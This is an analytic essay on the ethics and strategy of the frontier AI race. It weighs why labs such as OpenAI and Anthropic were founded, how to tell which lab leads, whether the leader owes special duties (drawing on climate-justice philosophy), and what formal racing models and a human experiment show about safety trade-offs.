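OpenAI's founders had better evidence of a rival than Szilard did, because DeepMind openly aimed to build general AI and had Google's money behind it. But they had much less evidence that DeepMind was close to succeeding. Musk guessed in early 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he advised his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That advice is sensible for a car company, which loses little by preparing for competition that never comes, but bad for someone who enters a dangerous race only because a rival is in it, since overestimating the rival can create the race. Szilard overestimated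 Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, and his own country, the United States, built one.

Altman's claim that AI was going to happen anyway was a guess in 2015, and OpenAI's later success cannot prove it, because OpenAI itself did much to make it true. Anthropic's founders had better evidence for the claim in 2021, when Google and OpenAI were both training large language models. By 2024, when Safe Superintelligence opened, it was almost certain. The claim has become easier to defend with each founding, partly because of the earlier ones. The date is still uncertain, and a founder can still bring it forward.

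Rotblat could leave because he had joined for one reason and noticed when it no longer held. A founder could similarly write down in advance what would be a reason to stop. Amodei gives one such condition when he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition concerns the technology, so it would not apply if Anthropic's rivals turned out to be slower or more careful than it had feared. Leaving would also be harder for a company than it was for Rotblat, because its investors and staff would have to give up something valuable.

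### George and the second laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health, with small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George objects that he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

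Someone who judges only by outcomes would say that George should obviously accept the job, since his family will have an income and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams thought that George should refuse. He also objected to treating acceptance as obviously right, because that ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and not just for what happens. If George must drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, he hardly has any deep commitments.

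This objection applies to an engineer who thinks building frontier AI is wrong but joins a laboratory to do it less badly than the next applicant would. It applies less to Amodei. He thinks that AI could cure most major diseases and that people can build it safely, so he is acting on his convictions.

In another way George has a better case than a founder, because taking the job keeps the zealous man out of it. A founder keeps nobody out. Google's researchers kept working after OpenAI opened, and OpenAI kept going after some of its people left to start Anthropic. To be in a founder's position, George would have to open a second weapons laboratory, hoping that its better safety rules would influence the first, and make weapons good enough to keep his funding. He could work slowly in the original job, but a founder who works slowly will lose the place near the frontier that was supposed to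 give the company its influence.

So people who think that George should take the job can still reject the argument for founding a company. The two cases differ less if the new company mostly draws away staff and money that would otherwise have helped a less careful one. OpenAI did some of this. In February 2016 it was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow from Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups. Brockman called him one of the two best scientists in the field who were not at OpenAI. But OpenAI also brought in new money. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion instead of $100 million so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

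### How close to the frontier a company needs to be

Anthropic's 2023 argument about research supports being near the frontier, but not being ahead. A researcher who wants to study deception in highly capable models needs such a model, and can learn from it even if a rival built a similar one six months earlier. The delay is still a drawback, because by then the rival may have released its model without knowing what the research would have found. That could justify staying close behind the leader, or persuading the leader to let outside researchers study its models.

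In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. He compared trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This partly supports the founders' case, since speeding up does less harm if nobody could have used the lost time well. But it also makes the research on those models look less valuable, and that research was one of Anthropic's main reasons for existing. Anthropic could reply that it needed to see how its methods changed as models grew, which required starting with weaker ones.

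The harm a new company does by speeding up AI development depends on whether the speedup continues. Suppose models worth studying would arrive after five years and dangerous ones after eight, leaving three years for safety research. If the company brings both dates forward by a year, researchers still have three years. But if it makes the whole field 20% faster, the models arrive after about 4.2 and 6.7 years, and researchers have only two and a half. A company that keeps competing after its first launch will probably have an effect closer to the 20% speedup than to the one-year shift.

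By November 2026, Amodei wanted to lead because the leader has more influence over other companies, although he conceded that leading also speeds up the field. He added in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, so by his own account Anthropic could have some influence without the lead. Its founding documents justified the drawbacks of staying close enough to the lead to do research. Leading has greater drawbacks, and Anthropic has to show that the additional influence justifies them.

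### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it would never lead. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen had a similar impression. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports both and describes this as Anthropic's general attitude around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment".

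In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and announced that they set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest outperformed its peers on most common tests. *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the launch. A critic replying to it quoted the announcement alongside Moskovitz's account and accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans.

Others thought the critics had misremembered. One commenter on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* wrote that people had got the impression that "Anthropic intends to stay behind the frontier", but that the actual statements were closer to "stay on the frontier". The commenter added that, apart from one test, Claude 3 did not do much better than the year-old GPT-4 and did worse than a newer version of it. But the commenter agreed that Anthropic had benefited from this impression among effective altruists,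 whose movement tries to do the most good it can and gave the company much of its early support. An Anthropic employee also recalled that, before joining, he had never thought the company had ruled out advancing the state of the art.

Anthropic's published statements support its defenders. In 2023 it promised only to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which rules out very little. But it had just explained that it released Claude once the gap with other public models was smaller, and a reader could easily have taken this for a policy of never going first. The evidence for the private assurance comes from the recollections of several people who spoke to Amodei, and there is no public record of what he told them. He may have described what the company was doing and hoped to keep doing, while his listeners heard a promise. This would not be lying, but Anthropic could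 have corrected the misunderstanding and, according to the forum post, still had not done so months after the Claude 3 launch.

Anthropic has since taken the lead, so it hardly matters now whether Claude 3 moved the frontier. Amodei now writes of giving up parts of "our commercial lead" for the mission. Anthropic owes an explanation to people who invested or took jobs because they expected it to stay behind. Regardless of what anyone promised, everyone else has reason to care mainly about whether Anthropic's lead has made AI more dangerous.

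### Whether one more racer was worth it

Critics of all three companies point out that each founding added a competitor. People worried about Google founded OpenAI, people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief scientist founded Safe Superintelligence. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer way to build AI. Each founder could claim to be more careful than existing competitors, and future founders can make the same claim.

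This pattern is a problem for the premise that it matters who builds AI. If OpenAI's founders meant well and their own colleagues soon left to do better, founders' good intentions are a poor guide to how a company will later behave. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 document, Matuschak objected that it did not discuss anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". OpenAI faced such pressure early. In December 2015 it described itself as free of any obligation to make money, and nine months later it was negotiating with Microsoft to buy $60 million of computing for $10 million.

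Matuschak also complained that Anthropic had not explained how its actions would affect other laboratories. Amodei's account of the race to the top partly answers this complaint, but not the one about incentives.

Sincere founders are also likely to enter the race too often. Suppose one more company would do slightly more harm than good, and ten groups each consider founding one. If each group has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its company would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group acts, and the others cannot undo its decision. A founder can guard against the curse by asking why other people who were just as worried and able decided to stay out.

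Anthropic's defenders can point to real achievements. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan to add stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and other leading companies later published their own versions. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* credits Anthropic for this but argues that it later abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic has also published safety methods that anyone can use, and it held Claude back in 2022. Amodei's story about recruits is harder to assess, because he has an interest in it and the other companies have not said what changed their minds.

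These gains would justify a new company only if they outweighed the extra pressure. Suppose that three companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, and that whichever does so has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company then enters, with a 10% chance, and all four are equally likely to be first. The total risk falls to ¾ × 20% + ¼ × 10%, or 17.5%. But if the extra competition raises every company's risk by a fifth, the total is 21%, which is higher than it was without the newcomer. The newcomer lowers the total risk only if competition raises every company's risk by less than a seventh. If the newcomer's example also leads its rivals to take precautions that would cut their risk from 20% to 18%, the total would be 19.2% even with the extra fifth from competition, slightly below the original 20%.

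Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to say which side of the line Anthropic or OpenAI falls on, but some records would help. Rivals' internal schedules from before and after each Claude release would show whether they had brought launches forward or shortened testing in response. Minutes from the meetings where rivals adopted their own safety policies might show whether they were copying Anthropic or preparing for regulation. Researchers would also need to know whether those policies ever delayed a release or caught a serious fault, because a company can copy a document without becoming any safer. To test whether careful founders build safer systems, researchers would need counts of serious incidents at each company, defined the same way and adjusted for the number of people using its models.

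It is harder to find out what the founders would have done otherwise. According to Anthropic, its founding team had led the training of GPT-3. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or helped it build GPT-4 sooner. Investors would have put some of the money they gave Anthropic into OpenAI or Google instead, and some into investments outside AI. Critics who only count companies miss the possibility that Anthropic's founders slowed OpenAI down by leaving.

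## Who counts as the leader, and why the leader might owe more

On 28 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The day before, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58. Anthropic regained first place in November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). By 18 November Google's best model was third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

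Whether the leader of a race owes more than the other participants depends partly on what we mean by being ahead. It would be strange for Google to have taken on an extra duty on 28 October and lost it within three weeks.

### How to tell who is ahead

Benchmark rankings are public, but their order depends on which tests they include. On 30 September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later, after Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had led the index with 57 points in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but by the end of September its score was 30, although the model had not become worse.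 The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Different testers also name different leaders. The Decoder reported that in February Gemini 3.1 Pro was four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index. On the research group Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same month, scores 155.9. The margin of error for each of Epoch's scores spans about ten points, so the three companies were effectively level on that index.

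A model also usually holds first place only briefly. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the longest lead since then lasted little more than three months. A company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models. Anthropic was ahead in June, July and September, each time with a different model. Claude Fable 5 was nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model when tested in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was first in July (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.1 was first in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

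Outsiders may be unable to test a lab's best system. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* pointed out that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Testers could examine Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. On about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, those safeguards passed the work to an older model, so Anthropic's caution may have lowered its score. Rivals also keep systems back, so even the leader cannot be sure that it leads. It has to act on its best estimate, as it does when it tells investors how far ahead it is.

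Computing power is a better guide to what a lab could build next than to what it has already built. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, imply that xAI used about 7.6 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later. Revenue is an even weaker guide to capability, since a company like Google can earn most of its money from advertising, but it helps show who could afford a delay.

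The right measure of who leads depends on why we are asking. A lab's best system, released or not, determines which dangers it could create before anyone else. Public rankings matter more for the pressure a lab puts on its rivals, because rivals react to what they can see. Since first place changes so often, any extra duty should apply to every lab close to the top, rather than shift with each release.

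### Contribution, benefit and capacity

Governments have had a similar argument about climate change. Under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), every country has a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries "should take the lead". Taking the lead here means acting first and doing more, whether or not a country has the best technology. Article 3(1) bases this on countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" (reproduced in *Sustainable Development*). The preamble adds that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). The convention therefore supports two reasons for unequal duties, countries' contributions to the problem and their capabilities, and leaves open how much each one matters.

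Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), considers these reasons separately. He begins with contribution, citing the rule that children should clean up their own mess. When one party has gained by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others may ask it to carry extra burdens until it has made up for at least what it gained. Rich countries object that nobody knew about global warming when their factories first burned coal. Shue replies that ignorance may protect them from punishment but doesn't cancel their responsibility for the damage. He adds that someone who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating the other person as a servant.

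On this view, it matters less that OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. Even if they could not have foreseen Google's panic, the people whom that panic exposed to extra risk could ask OpenAI to help reduce it. The comparison with carbon emissions is imperfect, because carbon dioxide warms the planet without anyone else making a decision. Google's managers chose to relax their checks, so they are partly responsible for the extra risk.

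Shue treats benefit as part of contribution. Rich countries owe more because they kept most of the gains from activities that harmed everyone. This also helps him answer people who say they did not run nineteenth-century factories. A child born in Belgium in 1975 still gained from Belgium's industrial past, while one born in Bangladesh did not. Similarly, someone who invests in OpenAI today had no part in launching ChatGPT but hopes to profit from it.

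Benefiting from the race can also create responsibility, separately from contributing to it. A chip maker that sells to every lab profits from the race even if it did nothing to start it, so it might owe something towards making the race safer. Rich countries sometimes argue that everybody has gained from their inventions, and Shue answers that poor countries mostly had to pay for them. His answer works less well for chatbots, which many people use for free, though people who have never used one also bear some of the risk.

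Having more resources can create a duty even for someone who has done nothing wrong. Shue's principle is that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common task. Suppose three people earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and each has to give a third. The poorest has $600 left but needs $750 to survive, so an equal rate is unfair. This argument doesn't excuse a small AI lab from paying for safety testing, because a company closing is not comparable to a person starving. Restaurants, for example, have to undergo hygiene checks even when they are struggling financially.

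Capacity includes more than money. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) proposed criteria for sharing the work of cutting emissions, and it listed the opportunity to reduce emissions separately from the ability to pay. A rich country that already gets its electricity from dams can afford large cuts but has fewer left to make. Likewise, a rich lab with mediocre models can pay for safety research, but holding back its own models would not delay the world's most capable system.

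The political theorist Iris Marion Young divided capacity differently in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), which discusses sweatshops. Sweatshops survive because many shoppers, retailers and factory owners follow ordinary commercial rules. Under Young's "social connection model", everyone who takes part in such a system shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. How much each person or organization should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. A large clothing brand has power over its suppliers, and a well-off shopper is privileged enough to change habits without hardship. The workers have the strongest interest in change, and their unions have the collective ability to press for it.

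Under Young's test, a leading lab in an AI race would bear the most responsibility because of its power, and a rich one because of its privilege. The labs' employees would also bear some because they have some collective ability, as the 1,171 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* showed. The public has the strongest interest in safety, though it has less power over what the labs do than the labs or their employees have.

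Great powers offer another comparison. In *Special Responsibilities* (2012), Mlada Bukovansky and five other scholars of international relations studied how states with equal legal standing deal with large inequalities in power. One way is to agree that powerful states have extra duties, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council do for keeping the peace. Bukovansky and her co-authors stress that these responsibilities depend on other states' agreement and do not follow from power alone. By that standard, an AI company cannot acquire a special responsibility just by announcing one.

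Shue's and Young's grounds do not depend on agreement in this way. If they are right, a leading lab may have a duty to test its models more thoroughly than other labs do, even if no one has asked it to. But it would need other people's agreement before claiming any authority to decide how fast the whole field should go.

Agreements can also give the powerful a privilege as well as a duty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and the other members promised never to acquire them. In return, the treaty committed its members to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five states still have nuclear weapons. An agreement that gave leading labs special duties could fail in the same way if it also let them keep racing while others had to stop.

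### Three invented labs

Shue wanted to show that his principles all lead to the same conclusion about who should pay for protecting the climate. For AI labs, they can easily lead to different conclusions, for example if lab A started the race and is now second, lab B leads, and lab C entered late with the most money.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months by which it sped up the field | 12 | 6 | 2 |
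| Yearly profit from AI | $4 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Spare cash | $10 billion | $30 billion | $160 billion |
| Months behind the best system | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The labs have to share a $1 billion bill for independent safety tests. If they divide it by contribution, A pays $600 million, B $300 million and C $100 million. If they divide it by benefit, A pays $200 million, B $500 million and C $300 million. If they divide it by spare cash, A pays $50 million, B $150 million and C $800 million. Shue might ask even more of C, since he favours higher rates for those who have more.

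Someone who gives the three grounds equal weight can average these amounts. A then pays $283 million, B $317 million and C $400 million. If contribution counts twice as much as each of the other grounds, A pays the most, at $363 million. No set of weights is obviously correct, so people who accept all three grounds may still disagree about who owes the most.

Some duties are not financial. Only B can hold back the most capable system, and neither money from C nor an apology from A would delay B's next model. B will also probably meet new dangers first, so it has a duty to warn the others. A can publish what it knows about how its launch affected its rivals, and C can pay for outside research.

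The initiator and the leader may therefore owe different things, even when they are the same company. OpenAI was both in the spring of 2023, having recently set off the rush to release chatbots and just taken the lead with GPT-4. Its ability to slow frontier development shrank as other labs caught up. Its responsibility for its part in starting the rush did not pass to Anthropic or Google when they overtook it, though they owe something for their own later escalations.

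### Whether a larger duty would backfire

B could object that it is ahead because it worked harder, and that a special duty on the leader would punish success. People make the same objection to higher tax rates for the rich. Shue answers that fairness and incentives are different matters, and that worries about incentives often assume that maximum production and limitless growth are desirable. People who worry about an AI race reject that assumption, and many of them would welcome a larger duty on the leader if it made labs a little less eager to be first.

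The duty could also create a worse incentive if it depended on public rankings, because a lab could escape it by hiding its best model from testers, and outsiders would then know less about the dangers. Basing the duty on a lab's best internal system would be better, provided that inspectors can examine it. Extending the duty to labs just behind the leader would also give them less reason to stay second on purpose.

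Another objection is that a careful leader may do more good by staying ahead. Suppose the leader, B, is careful and A is reckless. If B slows down, A may take the lead and release something dangerous. This could be a good reason for B to keep going, depending on how A would react. But this reason holds only if B's position gives it unusual influence over the race, and that influence is one of the reasons to expect more from B. Amodei makes a similar assumption when he defends Anthropic's lead by arguing that a leader can pull others towards safer practice. If he is right, Anthropic has a larger duty than its followers, even if slowing down is not the best way to fulfil it.

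The duty could instead be to share safety methods, let outsiders examine unreleased models, or give up some profit for safety work. B should also say in advance what would make it slow down, because the argument for staying ahead will be just as tempting next year.

The worry that followers will use the leader's duty as an excuse is harder to answer. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, set binding emissions limits for developed countries only. The United States never ratified it, partly because China had no limit, and China became the largest annual emitter, passing the United States, about a decade after the agreement. Giving some countries a larger duty thus let others do little and gave the United States a reason to refuse its own part.

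But the followers have duties too. In an essay for the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), Shue criticizes both countries that deny their historical responsibility and countries that claim a licence to develop however they please. He thinks both want to keep the benefits of their economies for themselves while avoiding accountability for the pollution they impose on everyone else.

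One actor's larger duty does not cancel another's. Suppose a child is drowning near a lifeguard and a strong swimmer. The lifeguard has the greater duty, because rescuing people is his job and he has trained for it. But if he does nothing, the swimmer still has to go in, and he can't excuse his own failure to act by saying that the lifeguard's was worse.

The $1 billion testing bill is different because it is a fixed sum, so whatever one lab pays, the others save. Most of a lab's duties to outsiders don't shrink when another lab does more. B's tests of its own model don't protect a hospital patient from C's model, so C has to test its model properly even if B ought to do much more. C might still argue that slowing down would be pointless while B races on, but that is a prediction, and B's larger duty is no evidence for it.

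### Leading countries

The three grounds agree more for countries than for labs. American companies made many of the early moves in the race, and on 27 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models in Artificial Analysis' ranking. Much of the profit will go to American investors. Contribution, benefit and capacity therefore all point to the United States, much as they pointed to the rich countries in Shue's argument about the climate.

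Contribution is the weakest of the three reasons why the American government might have a special duty, because the government did not order the launch of ChatGPT. Its capacity is a better reason. Unlike a company, a government can make rules for every lab in its territory at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by being careful. Since most of the leading labs are American, the United States could remove much of the competitive pressure they cite without waiting for China.

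It could not remove all of it, because Chinese labs are not very far behind. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's October index but had the best score on one of the nine tests, which measures how well models work in the command line.

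China's government can also make rules for its own labs, so it has a substantial duty even if the American one is larger. A Chinese official would therefore be wrong to say that safety was only the leader's problem. If a Chinese lab took the lead, China would gain the main power to delay the most capable system, and the duties that come with it. The United States would still owe whatever it owes for its part in starting the race.

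## What being ahead changes: models and an experiment with leaders and followers

A lead gives a developer more power over the race and may also weaken its excuse for racing. While the developer can slow down without losing its lead, it has less reason than a follower to say that competition forces it to race.

This argument holds only if a lead relieves pressure, which is not obvious. The leader has the most to protect, and may fear a rival close behind as much as a follower fears a rival in front. Any relief must also depend on the size of the lead, which is hard to measure.

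### How much safety a lead buys

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how fast it could work without precautions. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

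Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is greater by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*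 when its lead is smaller than *e*, and 1 when it is larger.

With *e* = 0.8, a small lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.125, so the race ends in disaster 87.5% of the time. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is worth much more to it than the 0.1 it would get by losing. A large lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.75 and a 25% risk of disaster. At a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still finish first.

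We can convert these leads into months by comparing them with the time a team could save by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save a year, a six-month lead counts as 0.5 and allows a safety level of 0.625. If it would save only six months, the same lead counts as 1 and allows complete safety. The pressure on the leader therefore falls as its lead grows. A leader that is barely ahead is under almost as much pressure as its follower, but one with a large lead cannot blame its rivals if it cuts corners.

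Even a narrow leader may have an option that the model leaves out, which is to quit the race for good. With a lead of 0.1, it expects to get 0.125 from winning. If it quit, the only other team would have nobody to beat and would do best to take every precaution. The former leader would then get more, 0.2, from its rival's success. This works only with two teams, and only if the leader cannot come back, because it would be tempted to return as soon as its rival slowed down.

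A developer with a small lead can also try to reduce the enmity. Bova and colleagues add to the model a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes coming first less important. If all the firms pledged half the prize to causes they valued as much as their own profits, an enmity of 0.8 would fall to 0.4. A lead of 0.1 would then allow a safety level of 0.25, twice the previous level. A developer that uses its small lead as an excuse should therefore also be able to explain what it did to make losing matter less.

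In the model, disaster is more likely on average when everyone knows who is ahead. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the risk of disaster is 75%. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is about 83%, because teams cut precautions most when they can see that the race is close. With five teams that know all capabilities, the risk rises to about 92%.

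### When a leader would pause

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms that, like real developers, can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The further that firm is above the threshold, the greater the risk.

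Only the leader's capability affects this risk, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer. A follower that pauses gives up profit without reducing the risk. In the pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower therefore always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold if they are above it, and then advance with it at speed *g*.

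Whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. The cutoffs between racing and pacing depend on how strongly a firm's profit rises with its own capability (*α*) and falls with its rival's (*β*).

| Effective hazard | Stable pattern | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
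|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In the lowest range, each firm earns more by racing than it would if both paced forever. In the highest range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so it cannot justify racing by citing competitive pressure. In the middle range, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

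Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower has 0.1. If the leader races immediately, its expected profit is 0.3448 times its current profit rate. If it slows to the threshold's speed and the follower catches up and keeps racing, it gets 0.3396, or about 1.5% less. But if the follower starts pacing when it catches up, their formulas give the leader about 0.370, or 7% more than racing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the follower will start pacing too.

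The numbers are only illustrative, but a 1.5% loss of profit would be a poor excuse for exposing outsiders to a disaster. The firms in the model consider only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about society's losses.

A leader can also go so fast that it no longer wants to pause. If it is far above the threshold, it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up and would still be running a risk in the meantime, so it prefers to race forever. A real company in that position could truthfully say that it would lose too much by pausing, but its own earlier speed would be part of the reason.

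Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. The firms in the model cannot change how fast the threshold rises, but a real leader can speed it up by doing more safety research and publishing the results, which can give its rivals a stronger reason to pace as well.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm's newest work earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. During that lag, a firm can race in secret while pretending to pace. If the lag is six months and pacing means going at half speed, the firm gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but the firm that cheated keeps its head start. In the middle range, firms therefore keep pacing only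 if the lag is short enough. The limit is tighter when they fear a disaster less. With a constant hazard and the other numbers as before, the longest lag at which they keep pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company to report on unreleased models could shorten the lag. Their reports would also help a leader find out whether it is ahead. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, thought it quite possible that Chinese developers "have things privately that are really, really good". He was guessing, but American developers cannot easily rule it out.

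The two models seem to differ on whether information is good for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can tempt them to cut corners but cannot help them cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. The second model is closer to the present race, in which companies release new AI systems every few weeks and watch what the others do. The first may be a better guide to a final sprint in which companies have no time to respond to each other.

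### An experiment with human players

Both models assume that developers calculate perfectly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people behave in a race, and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* in July 2026. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company. In every round, each player chose between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5. If only one player moved Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units in the round and the other earned 0.6.

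The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback, in which a winner would lose everything earned in the race. For a winner who always moved Unsafe, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Moving Unsafe half the time halved the risk, and losers faced none.

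The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they moved Unsafe. Neither hypothesis held. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round onwards, players in the 60% and 90% groups both moved Unsafe about 56% of the time. The figure was 64% in a 10% group, which the researchers added after players behaved differently from what their original model predicted.

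They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions. Exploratory analysis like this can suggest explanations, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Among players who had just moved Safe, a rival's Unsafe move predicted more Unsafe play in the next round (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). If there were no real association, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 0.2% of the time. A coefficient of this size would raise a 50% chance of moving Unsafe to about 65%.

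A lead mattered less consistently. After both players had moved Safe, each step of lead reduced Unsafe play (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance of moving Unsafe to about 43%. But the analysis adds an interaction of +0.466 for players who had just moved Unsafe. If their rival had moved Safe, the combined coefficient is +0.170, so players with a larger lead were slightly more likely to move Unsafe again.

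The study's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. When the researchers left out the interactions, a lead had no clear effect, and the estimate was slightly positive. When they kept the interactions but ignored players' first moves, the effect after mutual Safe play shrank to −0.238 (*p* = 0.113). In a regression they had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the coefficient for the rival's Unsafe move fell to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

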